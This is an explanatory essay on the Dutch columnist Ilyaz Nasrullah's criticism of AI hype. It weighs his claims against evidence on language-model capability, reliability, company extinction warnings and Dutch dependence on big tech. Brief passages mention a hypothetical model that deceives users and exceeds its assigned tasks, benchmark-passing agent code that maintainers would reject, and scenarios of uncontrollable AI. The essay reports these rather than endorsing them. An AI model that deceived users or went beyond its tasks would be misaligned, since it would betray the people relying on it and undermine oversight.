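# Ilyaz Nasrullah on AI hype and big tech

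## Who Ilyaz Nasrullah is and what he writes

Ilyaz Nasrullah is a Dutch computer scientist and digital strategist who writes about technology for the national newspaper *Trouw*. Since 2023 he has argued that politicians, journalists and companies credit artificial intelligence with far more than it can do. He made a podcast and essay series on the subject, *Welkom in de AI-fabriek* ("Welcome to the AI factory"), and in September 2026 he published a book, *Dit is AI* ("This is AI").

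He mainly criticizes AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Many of the claims he disputes are about language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. He blames much of the hype on big tech, the few very large, mostly American companies that supply much of the world's software, cloud computing and AI.

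### Career and column

Nasrullah studied computer science at Delft University of Technology and holds the title "ir.", which is used by Dutch university engineering graduates. According to Speakers Academy, his lecture agency, he advises startups, large companies and governments on digital strategy and innovation. PublicSpaces, a Dutch coalition of public organisations that hosted him at its 2026 conference, calls him a specialist in artificial intelligence. That description is fair if it means a commentator with technical training. None of his profiles mentions AI research or building language models, so his arguments have to rest on the evidence he presents rather than inside experience.

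*Trouw* began in 1943 as an underground resistance paper and is now a general daily published six times a week. According to a clipping from Trouw (2026), dated 28 March, it has a circulation of 85,833 and reaches 205,999 people, just over 1% of Dutch residents. These figures are for the whole paper and don't show how many people read the technology column.

Nasrullah's publisher, his agency and PublicSpaces all mention his *Trouw* column, but none of them says when it began or how often it appears. It was apparently still running in the autumn of 2026, because the sales description for the audiobook of his *Dit is AI* (2026), which came out on 22 September, refers to his technology columns for the paper in the present tense.

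### The podcast

In the autumn of 2023, Nasrullah interviewed six Dutch AI experts for *Welkom in de AI-fabriek*, a series he made for *Trouw* and BNR Nieuwsradio, a Dutch news and business station. Essays accompanied the episodes. The first episode, Trouw's *ChatGPT wordt niet veel beter meer. Waar komt dat door?* (2023), appeared on 21 October and lasted 41 minutes. In it, Nasrullah discussed how ChatGPT works with Pascal Wiggers, who leads a research group on responsible IT at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. Nasrullah's publisher and PublicSpaces mention the series, but neither names its guests or the subjects of the essays.

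The title of that episode translates as "ChatGPT isn't getting much better any more. Why is that?" The premise turned out to be wrong, as the history of the models since 2023 shows. It is harder to tell whether Nasrullah held it himself. Editors often write headlines, and his role was to ask the questions, so neither the title nor what his guests said is necessarily his opinion.

Wiggers is a good example of why this matters. His lecture *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie* (2025) ("Beautiful unreliable technology") has headings on what AI cannot do and on unreliable technology, which fit Nasrullah's views. But it also has headings on reasoning and the use of tools, and one that reads "Beyond the stochastic parrot". Critics use "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning. In October 2026, Nasrullah still described chatbots in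 similar terms. Wiggers and Nasrullah both worry about reliability, but they may well disagree about how much chatbots do beyond stringing words together.

### The book and the interviews around it

Nasrullah's *Dit is AI* is a 208-page paperback subtitled "The false promise of artificial intelligence", with a foreword by the novelist Abdelkader Benali. In its summary, the publisher, Nieuwezijds, says that AI is not clever, has no understanding and will never be all-powerful, and that it falls short of the high expectations and will continue to do so. The publisher associates the systems with bad science, faulty technology, financial fantasies, naive policymakers, wronged citizens, exploited data workers and ecological disaster. It proposes realism and effective regulation as the remedy.

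Those charges can be judged separately. The forecast that AI will never meet expectations is the most vulnerable, because better systems can refute it, and it also depends on whose expectations he means. The charges about data workers, wronged citizens and the environment would still hold even if the systems worked perfectly. Some of the harms would get worse, because a tool that works well spreads further, uses more electricity in total and gives its owner more power. So even if Nasrullah is badly wrong about what AI can do, much of the book's case for regulation is unaffected. Evidence that a company treats its data workers badly also doesn't show whether its model can reason.

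The book's endorsers include Eric Smit, a founder of the investigative platform Follow the Money; Marleen Stikker, the founder of the research institute Waag Futurelab; and Felienne Hermans, a professor of computer science education in Amsterdam. Their support associates the book with Dutch critics of big tech, but the endorsements are sales copy and don't count as evidence.

"I'm not bringing a popular message," Nasrullah told Hans van Willigenburg in *De AI-bubbel*, an interview published in the magazine HP/De Tijd in August 2026. He then asked whether he should stand by while hundreds of billions went into speculative technology. Van Willigenburg compared him with Alexander Klöpping, a Dutch entrepreneur who became famous explaining new technology on television, and Nasrullah insisted that he was not after that kind of fame or influence.

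Nasrullah gave two radio interviews after the book's launch in Rotterdam on 24 September. The first, NPO Radio 1's *Bangmakerij over AI is onterecht zegt Ilyaz Nasrullah* (2026) ("Scaremongering about AI is unwarranted, says Ilyaz Nasrullah"), came a day later, after weeks of warnings from Silicon Valley about uncontrolled AI. He responded that people overestimate what AI can do and that the danger lies with the people behind it. The second was on the Saturday programme *Nieuwsweekend* on 10 October. Its introduction, in NPO Radio 1's *De valse belofte van kunstmatige intelligentie* (2026), compared the status of AI to that of the philosopher's stone. A written report of the interview, NPO Radio 1's *Kunstmatige intelligentie belooft veel, maar is volgens Ilyas Nasrullah minder intelligent*, misspells his first name but quotes him at some length and is the best short source for his position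 in his own words.

### What he sells

Nasrullah earns money from this subject through his book, advice and lectures. Speakers Academy offers him as a keynote speaker, with set talks on how algorithms make decisions, human-centred innovation and "everything Big Tech doesn't tell you" about AI. He also prepares talks on request, and past clients have asked for talks on addiction to dating apps, the pitfalls of European policy on digital identity and the literary side of video games.

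The agency's text is promotional, and calls his knowledge broad and deep because the agency wants clients to hire him, but it is still useful for showing what he offers to argue in public. He also has competing interests of his own. He sells lectures on what the industry hides, so he has a reason to find that it hides a great deal. But he also advises companies on digital innovation, which gives him a reason to keep innovation respectable, since a client who gives up on new technology no longer needs a digital strategist. Neither interest makes his arguments false, but both are worth remembering where he asserts something without giving evidence.

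### Innovation and progress

The principle behind Nasrullah's criticism predates ChatGPT and isn't specific to AI. According to his PublicSpaces profile, he believes innovation is useful and necessary but objects to the tacit assumption that all innovation is by definition progress. The profile adds that he is motivated by a wish to use technology so that it works for everyone.

In his lecture on human-centred innovation, Nasrullah argues that the term's existence shows that most innovation does not centre on people. He then discusses research finding that innovation often aims at efficiency, and contrasts examples that serve a system with examples that serve people.

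The existence of a term is weak evidence by itself about the world. Doctors began to speak of "evidence-based medicine" because some of them thought that too much practice rested on habit, but nobody could tell from the label how much of medicine lacked evidence. Similarly, the term "human-centred innovation" shows that somebody thought there was too little of it. The research would have to show how large the shortage is, and the agency's summary does not name the studies.

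Efficiency can also benefit people. If software lets a hospital read scans faster, the hospital saves money and the patient may wait less. The contrast between efficiency and human benefit is clearer when one asks who gains and who loses. An example Nasrullah gave on *Nieuwsweekend* illustrates this, although he was talking about AI there, not innovation in general. He objects to politicians who let AI write their important speeches. The politician saves time, but listeners get less of the personal involvement they expected. He doesn't think having someone check the text afterwards solves this, because "checking a text is not the same as thinking for yourself" about the message.

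On the same programme he said that AI can be valuable for detecting cancer early, provided that people test it carefully. He thinks other sectors too often lack that caution, and concludes that organisations in general should not use a system for a particular purpose until it is clear that it is reliable enough.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system and applies to each use of AI separately, which makes it much more moderate than the publisher's summary of the book. It doesn't define "reliable enough". A hospital could compare the software with a perfect reader of scans or with the tired radiologist who would otherwise do the work, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. The rule also doesn't account for the harm that delay during testing does to patients whose cancer a tested system would have caught. Nasrullah could reply that this harm is a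 reason to test sooner rather than to skip testing.

His complaint about speeches is different because better testing would not resolve it. Even if a language model wrote a flawless speech, he would still object that the politician had not done the thinking. A chatbot's reliability can change with each new model, but that does not settle whether a head of government ought to write her own speech, which is a question about the office.

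## Why he calls ChatGPT dumb, and what has happened since

In 2023 Nasrullah published a piece in *Trouw* titled "Val niet voor de hype: ChatGPT is echt heel dom" ("Don't fall for the hype: ChatGPT is really very dumb"). Part of his evidence was a chess test, which Wiggers discusses in his 2025 lecture. According to Wiggers, Nasrullah found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, couldn't play. Nasrullah wrote that it "starts spouting all sorts of nonsense in assertive language" straight after the opening move.

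Chess is a good test because a move is either legal or illegal, so confident commentary can't make up for a program that fails to track the board. GPT-3.5's training text almost certainly included analyses of games, which was enough for it to imitate the way players talk. If a chatbot sounds equally confident whether or not it is tracking the game, its tone is also no guide to its accuracy on medicine or tax law, where most readers can't spot mistakes. This is the strongest form of Nasrullah's case, and it holds even if the chatbot is usually right.

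He has kept to that judgement since. In *ir. Ilyaz Nasrullah*, an undated profile that his agency, Speakers Academy, uses to sell his lectures, he calls AI impressive but "a good deal dumber than you think". "Impressive" is friendlier than the 2023 title, but the summary of his 2026 book again denies that AI is clever or understands anything.

"Dumb" can mean that a program doesn't understand what it writes, that people can't rely on it, or that it won't get much better. These are separate claims. A pocket calculator, for example, almost never gets a sum wrong, even though it understands nothing.

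### How a language model produces an answer

Wiggers explains the process with a quiz question he has asked many people: which word comes next in "Do you take milk or sugar in your ..."? Most say coffee or tea. A language model does something similar by calculating a probability for every word it could add, such as 0.70 for "coffee", 0.25 for "tea" and 0.05 for everything else (these figures are invented). The software then picks a word at random, weighted by those probabilities, because always choosing the most likely word makes the text dull. It adds the word to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next one, until it picks an invisible symbol that ends the text.

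Earlier words change the odds of the next one. If someone in the same conversation has just asked for a cup of tea, "tea" becomes nearly certain. The model makes such connections through its parameters, numbers that set how strongly one word influences another. GPT-3.5 had 175 billion of them. They start out random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them step by step to make the words that actually come next in existing texts more probable.

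Developers call the remaining error the loss. For a text of N words it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually followed. If the next word is "coffee" and the model gave it 0.70, that word adds about 0.36 to the sum. If the next word is "cupboard" and the model gave it 0.01, it adds about 4.6. A lower loss therefore means better prediction. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.

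To turn a model that has only learned to predict text into a usable chatbot, developers train it on examples of questions and answers. People also rate its replies for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and the developers use the ratings to adjust it further. Wiggers thinks the rating probably takes tens of thousands of hours.

None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true. The output is still often true, because most of what people write about coffee or the Dutch constitution is roughly right. But where the training text offers little guidance, the most likely continuation is still a fluent sentence, even if it is false. Several models generated answers for Wiggers in which the Netherlands had had female prime ministers. One answer named Wilhelmina Drucker, supposedly in office from 1948 to 1958, but Drucker, a real Dutch feminist and politician, died in 1925. He regards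 such inventions, usually called hallucinations, as normal behaviour for a language model, not a temporary fault, because the same procedure also produces the right answers.

### Understanding

Describing a chatbot as a program that only strings words together is too simple, as Wiggers points out. He describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, traced the calculations inside one of its models. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first arrived internally at "Texas", an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and then at "Austin". When it wrote poetry, it selected possible rhyme words before it began the line. The researchers also found a mechanism that separates familiar from unfamiliar information, though it is far from perfect.

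Wiggers nevertheless denies that the models really reason, citing a riddle he gave to OpenAI's o3, a model built to work through problems in steps. In the classic version, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. Wiggers left out the rule about what can't be left together, which makes the puzzle trivial, but o3 still gave the classic solution with seven crossings. He asked it to think again, and after 42 seconds it replied that no shorter route existed. It dropped the missing rule and found the solution with five crossings only after another prompt and another 43 seconds.

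That is good evidence that a familiar pattern can override the words of a question. It's weaker evidence that the model doesn't reason at all, because it eventually solved the puzzle, and people who know the riddle may well misread it at first too. A study by Apple researchers has a similar weakness. It found that reasoning models solved simple logic puzzles and then failed abruptly as the puzzles got harder, but critics objected that the criteria for success were very strict.

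Wiggers also argues that language models lack bodily experience. A model can describe a walk in the rain but has never been wet, and it can design a spoon without any sense of how one lies in the hand. If understanding requires that kind of experience, Nasrullah is right that chatbots don't understand. But that would be true however well they performed, so it doesn't help predict what they will fail to do. If understanding means forming and using the right intermediate ideas, the Dallas experiment shows at least some understanding. The summary of Nasrullah's book does not specify which meaning he intends. His claim is much more interesting, but also much harder to defend, if he means the second.

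### Improvement

The claim that ChatGPT "isn't getting much better any more" comes from Trouw's title for the first podcast episode and may not be Nasrullah's own. The title gives no reasons for the claim, but there was a reasonable case for it. Models improve quite predictably as they grow, but Wiggers notes that a clear improvement takes roughly ten times the model size, training data and computing time. After a few such steps, a company could run short of text, chips or money.

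That reasoning overlooked other ways to make a chatbot better. Researchers noticed that models solved more problems when asked to work step by step. Developers then trained models on mathematics, programming and other tasks that a computer can mark, to teach them to write out intermediate steps. They also connected models to calculators, search engines and other software.

Some language models soon did better on Nasrullah's own test, a game of chess. In the months after he wrote, according to Wiggers, a user got an improved version of GPT-3.5 to play a proper game, while some newer models made many errors unless they received a carefully written prompt. By August 2025 the latest language models were playing a tournament with commentary by Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster. They were still far below professional level, and Carlsen says he beats ChatGPT without effort, but the "assertive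 nonsense" had gone. A single failed game in 2023 was therefore poor evidence of what language models could learn, or even of what a closely related model could already do.

Broader measurements show a similar trend. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update to those figures, gives an earlier estimate that this length doubled every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress from around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception among its four measures was a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies had not particularly been training their models for.

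More recently, improvement in prediction itself has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures for 13 models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had trained since GPT-3.5. The company had tested them on its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity went from shrinking by about 2% a year to about 14%.

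A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden drop happened because OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If that's right, the recent pace is a poor guide to the future, though the improvement remains.

It would also make the 2023 headline partly true. OpenAI's models improved slowly from 2022 to 2025 if judged only by how well they predicted text. ChatGPT still got much better in those years, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) helps explain why. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss, which measures text prediction, leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific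 problems. Pretraining loss therefore misses much of what users gained.

Whether progress will keep accelerating remains in dispute. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same training methods later. METR has tried to explain why broader capability indices don't show the sharp break in OpenAI's loss figures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Neither argument supports the headline, since both assume that models kept improving.

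GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of the first ChatGPT, could hardly solve a mathematical word problem when simply asked for the answer. By 2025, according to Wiggers, o3 was so good at mathematical problems that it surprised mathematicians. He also mentions a test by the writer Mark Lawrence, in which readers found it hard to tell short stories by AI from those by well-known fantasy authors. GPT-5 wrote the highest-rated story, to Lawrence's displeasure. Both results predate the sharp drop in OpenAI's loss figures, so they are a low estimate of what the models can do now.

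### Reliability

Nasrullah's warning about confident mistakes has held up better. ChatGPT once told Wiggers not to worry about King's Day falling on Friday the 13th, because superstition was no reason to panic. But King's Day, a Dutch public holiday, is in late April and never falls on the 13th. A model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data. Some models can look up newer information online, but otherwise a user who asks about a rule that has since changed may get the old one, worded just as politely and fluently. Wiggers also notes that some reasoning models, though more advanced, hallucinated more than simpler ones.

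Models can also lead each other to wrong answers. In an experiment that Wiggers describes, the master's student Daniel Dovger had language models discuss where Dutch parties stand and try to agree. For example, he told one that the green party GroenLinks is left-wing and progressive, and the other that it is right-wing and conservative. The models agreed within one round, without any real discussion and often on the wrong answer, so a second chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Wiggers's examples show what kind of mistake to expect, but he gives no error rates.

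AI agents show a different weakness in professional work. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code that agents had written to fix problems in existing software. All of it had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR cautions that better prompting or human feedback might help the agents, and newer models have come out since. Even so, the share of usable work in the study was far lower than the benchmark score.

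Such scores can mislead when the examples in a benchmark don't resemble how people use the model. Wiggers points out that once many people use a model, some will bring it situations it was never trained on. Nobody can predict what it will do then. He calls this the "jagged frontier", a term he borrows from Ethan Mollick, who writes about working with AI. In 2025 the same models could write reports close to the level of a master's student and then fail completely on a question that looked trivial.

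When a model performs unevenly, how far people can rely on it depends on both how many errors it makes and how easily they can catch them. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and software can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language, so a hundred failed attempts do little harm if one succeeds. But someone with a tax question may ask only once and act on the answer.

Wiggers calls AI "fundamentally unreliable" because the statistical method that lets it handle incomplete information also leads it to make superficial associations and overlook exceptions. He compares it to the weather forecast, which is useful as long as nobody follows it blindly. He therefore wants organisations to plan for errors when they introduce AI, rather than wait for a version that makes none. This advice is more practical than calling ChatGPT dumb, since a tool can be useful without understanding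 its subject.

### Is the hype justified?

The Belgian philosopher Lode Lauwaert (2025) takes almost the opposite view of chatbots, though he is not replying to Nasrullah. "I think the hype is justified," he writes in *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)*. He says chatbots can do many things quickly, often with much better results than he would have produced himself. He also credits AI more broadly with speeding up vaccine development and giving people with disabilities more independence.

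To demonstrate, he sat in a café near Ghent in May 2025 and asked ChatGPT for a job advertisement for a political journalist at the newspaper *De Tijd*. The text appeared within seconds and more or less matched what he had in mind. It also gave an email address for applications and promised a market-rate salary with fringe benefits, none of which he had mentioned. Job advertisements usually contain such details, so they were likely continuations of the text. An editor who knows the terms of the job would correct them in a minute, but if nobody checked the text before publication, it could commit the newspaper to benefits it had never agreed to offer.

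The example supports both men, because the program saved time on a dull task but also filled gaps with plausible details. Part of their disagreement is about what "hype" means. Lauwaert uses the word for the excitement about chatbots, which he thinks is deserved, while Nasrullah criticizes claims that go beyond the evidence. Lauwaert also wants to look past the excitement, but mainly because he expects further leaps in capability that will bring serious dangers. He thinks attention to familiar faults such as hallucination has distracted people from those larger risks.

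Developments since 2023 support Lauwaert's view of the technology's future. Anyone who took "dumb" to mean that chatbots were close to their limit was badly wrong. Nasrullah's advice not to trust an answer just because it is fluent still holds, since o3, a far stronger model than the one he tested, gave a fully confident answer recommending seven crossings when five were enough. Whether he is right that the programs understand nothing remains open, because it depends on what he would count as understanding.

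## Why he distrusts the AI companies' warnings and promises

Lauwaert expects AI to become dangerous because it will become much more capable. The heads of the largest AI companies have given similar warnings, but Nasrullah believes neither their warnings nor their promises.

In his lecture on what big tech leaves out, Nasrullah contrasts AI companies' warnings that AI could wipe out humanity with their fierce competition to build it. The companies also say that AI can bring a glorious future, and according to Speakers Academy, he thinks neither vision makes any sense. On the radio on 25 September 2026, he dismissed the latest warnings as "opgeklopte marketing" (puffed-up marketing), a phrase that NPO Radio 1 put in its headline. In *Ilyaz Nasrullah over AI in de journalistiek*, an interview for the Dutch trade site Villamedia, Helt (2026) writes that Nasrullah's book aims to persuade the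 general public to look more critically at the claims of AI companies and their protégés.

The agency's summary of the lecture gives his conclusion but not his reasoning. He probably argues that AI companies benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful, and that talk of extinction or paradise makes them sound that way. The companies are also hurrying to build these products, which nobody would do if they expected them to kill everyone. He would then conclude that the public should treat both predictions as advertising.

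### Two forecasts, one premise

Someone can consistently predict that AI could bring either ruin or glory. Nuclear fission made both power stations and bombs possible, because both use the energy it releases. Both forecasts about AI assume that the systems will become far more capable than they are now. Nasrullah attacks this assumption when he says that people overestimate what AI can do, and if it is false, both forecasts fail.

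His rejection of both the warnings and the promises therefore depends mostly on his doubts about AI's capabilities, and the evidence since 2023 has counted against those doubts. AI may still fall short of what either forecast requires, but the faults he found in early chatbots are now weak evidence that it will.

Those faults also count against the promise more than against the warning. A company that promises reliable medical advice needs a system that rarely makes mistakes, but a system can cause a disaster without being reliable or understanding anything. A computer worm, for example, can shut down a hospital. If AI makes confident mistakes, as Nasrullah says, that is a reason to worry about putting it in charge of anything important.

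He also says the danger lies with the people behind the technology. That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a machine turning evil by itself, but it doesn't address the fear that somebody will use a capable system to design a pathogen, or that a company will release one it can't control, since people are behind those dangers too.

### The argument from profit

How much should a company's warning change a reader's mind? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an answer:

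$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\neg D\mid W)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}\times\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \neg D)}$$

Here D means that the danger is serious, ¬D that it isn't, and W that the company warns of it. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance of serious danger, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks the company would issue the warning with a probability of 0.8 whether or not the danger was real, because it makes good advertising. The last fraction is then 1, and she stays at 10%. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

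If Nasrullah is right that the companies' warnings are marketing, they are not evidence for or against the danger. To argue that a warning makes the danger less likely, he would have to show that companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger, which doesn't follow from a profit motive. That motive can explain why a company would exaggerate, but it doesn't prove that the company did.

Warning of human extinction is also an odd way to advertise a product. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer. Nasrullah could reply that the danger of AI, unlike the danger of cigarettes, implies that the product is powerful. An investor who hears that a program might overpower humanity may conclude that it can certainly replace call centre workers. That's plausible, but the same warnings can frighten customers and invite regulation, so it isn't obvious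 that the companies gain overall.

### Racing while warning

The companies' conduct supports Nasrullah's distrust more strongly than their motives do, because building an AI system costs far more than warning about it. If they are willing to spend that much on AI, perhaps they don't believe it could kill everyone.

But a company could sincerely believe in the danger and still race to build AI. Suppose two companies think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both continue, 9% if only one stops and 2% if both stop (these figures are invented). A company that stopped alone would lose its business and reduce the risk by only one percentage point, while stopping together would reduce it by eight. Each company might therefore keep building while asking for rules that bind both.

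The claim that rivals would carry on regardless is also a convenient excuse, since any company can make it. It doesn't explain why someone who fears the race would found another company and join it. The best test is how a company behaves when caution costs it money. A sincere company should support binding rules even when they hurt its own products, and should sometimes hold back a product it could sell.

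Suppose a company tests a finished model and finds that it deceives users and goes beyond the tasks they give it. The company then cancels the launch and gives up the sales.

It would be hard to explain a company's decision to hold back a deceptive model as marketing alone, because a company that only wanted to sound dangerous could issue a warning and sell the model anyway. But the company would also have an ordinary commercial reason to hold it back, since a deceptive model is a bad product even if it threatens nobody's life. The decision would be good evidence that the company acts on its safety tests, but weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

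### People who warn without selling AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Graphic News' *Vrees dat AI leidt tot uitsterven van de mens* (2023) describes the signatories as "some 350 executives", including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hundreds of AI researchers signed too, according to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, so the list suits Nasrullah's argument less well than one made up only of executives would. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google.

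Some people who warn of extinction want AI companies to do less business. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer who runs a software firm, founded the campaign group PauseAI in 2023 after several years of reading about AI safety. He lobbies to slow down AI development, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. The radio programme on which Nasrullah spoke of marketing also introduced the subject with a warning from a researcher who had left OpenAI, the company whose product the warning would supposedly promote.

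David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He also heads Evitable, a nonprofit formed to help society confront the risks of AI. He therefore has a professional interest in people taking those risks seriously, just as Nasrullah has one in people doubting them, but neither interest shows who is right.

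Warnings from independent researchers can be evidence of danger even if the companies' warnings are not. Suppose such a researcher has a 60% chance of warning when the danger is serious and a 20% chance when it isn't. A reader who thought serious danger was 10% likely should raise her estimate to 25% after one warning. She shouldn't repeat the calculation for every signature, because researchers read the same papers and persuade one another. Three hundred signatures therefore represent far fewer than three hundred independent judgements.

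The signatories also claimed much less than the best-known pessimists. According to El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), two publications from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reject that forecast and still sign the 2023 statement, because a 2% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 160 million lives. To dismiss the statement as senseless, Nasrullah would need to show that the chance is close to zero, not just that the pessimists exaggerate.

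The Scientific American article offers him a better objection. It acknowledges that AI researchers in surveys regard extinction as plausible, but uses simple mathematics to argue that killing off humanity would not be easy. Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. This objection works regardless of the companies' motives or how clever AI becomes. However, existential risk usually includes permanent catastrophes short of extinction, and a disaster on that scale would justify most of the precautions the signatories want.

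### Who gains from the fear

In November 2023 the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer published *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Superintelligence on the loose"), Van Heezik's (2023) report on the rise of the movement concerned with existential risk. He describes a strong lobby that was influencing AI policy in Britain and the United States. A year earlier, he writes, people would probably have called anyone mad for predicting that a British prime minister would bring up human extinction by AI in a speech. Critics argued that the movement's success mainly benefits big tech.

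A minister who spends her time on future superintelligence has less time for the harm that existing software does. Expensive safety requirements can keep out small competitors, while the largest companies pay for them. Governments that think only a few firms understand the danger may let those firms help write the rules.

The critics' claim is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be true even if the companies aren't lying. Nasrullah shares the critics' suspicion of big tech, but his word "marketing" implies a purpose, which is harder to prove than an effect. Researchers can check the effect by looking at who attends the meetings, which rules governments adopt and who can afford to comply. Even a sensible law against a real danger may still favour the companies that can afford lawyers, and that would be a reason to write the law differently.

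A third position, compatible with much of what he wants, is that AI will keep improving but probably won't bring disaster or utopia soon, because people and organisations change slowly. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to train its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. On this view, governments should spend less effort on forecasts about superintelligence and more on preparing institutions for the systems they are about to use.

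Nasrullah also refuses to choose between doom and paradise, and his publisher's call for effective regulation is compatible with that kind of preparation. But he also predicts that AI won't meet the high expectations for it. The third position is easier to defend without that prediction, because then a better model next month wouldn't refute it.

### The promises

Promising a glorious future helps a company more obviously than warning of a catastrophe, because investors pay today for profits they expect later. The announcement of his book talk in Amsterdam on 8 October 2026, allai.events' *BOOKTALK || THIS IS AI*, goes further than his publisher's summary. It describes the AI revolution as an advanced form of deception, driven partly by financial speculation, and says the Global South bears much of the true cost.

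Deception and speculation are different charges. A company deceives people only if it knows or suspects that its promise is false, but investors can overpay for something everybody believes in. Speculation also does not show that a technology is worthless. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but the railways continued to operate. Even if Nasrullah is right that much of the money in AI is speculative, he may be wrong about what the technology will do.

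The headline of Nasrullah's Villamedia interview raises the question of whether AI makes journalists' work more enjoyable or mainly cheaper. Suppose a program transcribes interviews perfectly and saves a reporter five hours a week. Her editor can give her that time to investigate something, or cut one reporter in eight and keep the output the same (assuming a forty-hour week). The program works equally well in both cases. A company that promises to save time is therefore not promising that the reporter will benefit, because that depends on who controls the newsroom.

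### Power over the systems

The same question applies to a country that rents its software from a few foreign companies. Nasrullah spoke at the 2026 PublicSpaces conference, but the organization's profile of him doesn't name a session. The summaries of his book and lectures don't give a position on Dutch dependence on American technology. Other Dutch writers have made a detailed case about this dependence.

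Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford University, told the Dutch Senate in *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat* (2025) that digitalisation almost always means privatisation. She argues that every new technology a society embraces, including AI, therefore gives companies more power. These companies make decisions about free expression, gather intelligence, and build and defend critical infrastructure. In the Netherlands they are mainly American, in fields from cloud computing (renting storage and computing power in someone else's data centres) to cybersecurity.

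Customers find it hard to switch suppliers. A school that keeps its lessons, accounts and email with one supplier has to move all of them and retrain its teachers to switch. In an invented example where moving costs €40 per pupil and the alternative saves €10 per pupil a year, the school needs four years to break even. The supplier can therefore charge more than a competitor without losing the customer, and each extra service it sells makes leaving more expensive.

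In 2025 a political risk made the commercial one more urgent. The Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society for Dutch politicians and the public, published *Achter de macht van big tech* (van Eeden, Karstens and colleagues, 2025), a report on the factors behind big tech's power. Its cover photograph shows Donald Trump's second inauguration, which the heads of Meta, Amazon and Alphabet attended. Their attendance doesn't prove that their companies will do what a president wants, but a president can also use the law to compel them.

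Etienne Valk, a researcher in information law at the University of Amsterdam, gives an example on *Trouw*'s opinion page in *Europa moet digitaal op eigen benen staan* ("Europe must stand on its own feet digitally", 2025). He describes the concern that Trump's sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague could put evidence on Microsoft's servers out of reach. He doesn't report that this has happened, but a court that tries war crimes needs to copy its evidence before it loses access. Valk points out that many European schools and businesses also depend on Google and Microsoft, and he wants Europe to invest in its own software.

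In March 2025, the Dutch parliament passed non-binding motions against moving government systems to American clouds. That May, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom complained in *We are not at the mercy of Big Tech* that the defence secretary was visiting Amazon and Microsoft to learn about "bits and bytes". The organisation agrees that the country is at the mercy of big tech and that the United States could probably cut off its digital services at any moment. But it objects to fatalism, because the Netherlands has plenty of digital talent.

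Talent alone isn't enough, because somebody also has to pay for the move, keep the new systems secure and persuade thousands of civil servants to use them. The argument for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run and control its essential digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers, doesn't require a view on whether AI is clever. A ministry that loses access to its email server can't do its work, even though the server understands nothing. Sovereignty wouldn't make a chatbot more accurate either, since a Dutch model in a Dutch data centre can also make up facts, such as the name of a prime minister.

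But hype makes the dependence worse. A ministry that believes it will fall behind without AI has a reason to sign with whichever supplier can deliver first, and the suppliers with the most computing power are mostly American. If the ministry followed Nasrullah's rule and waited until a system was reliable enough for its purpose, it would also have time to ask how it could later leave the supplier.

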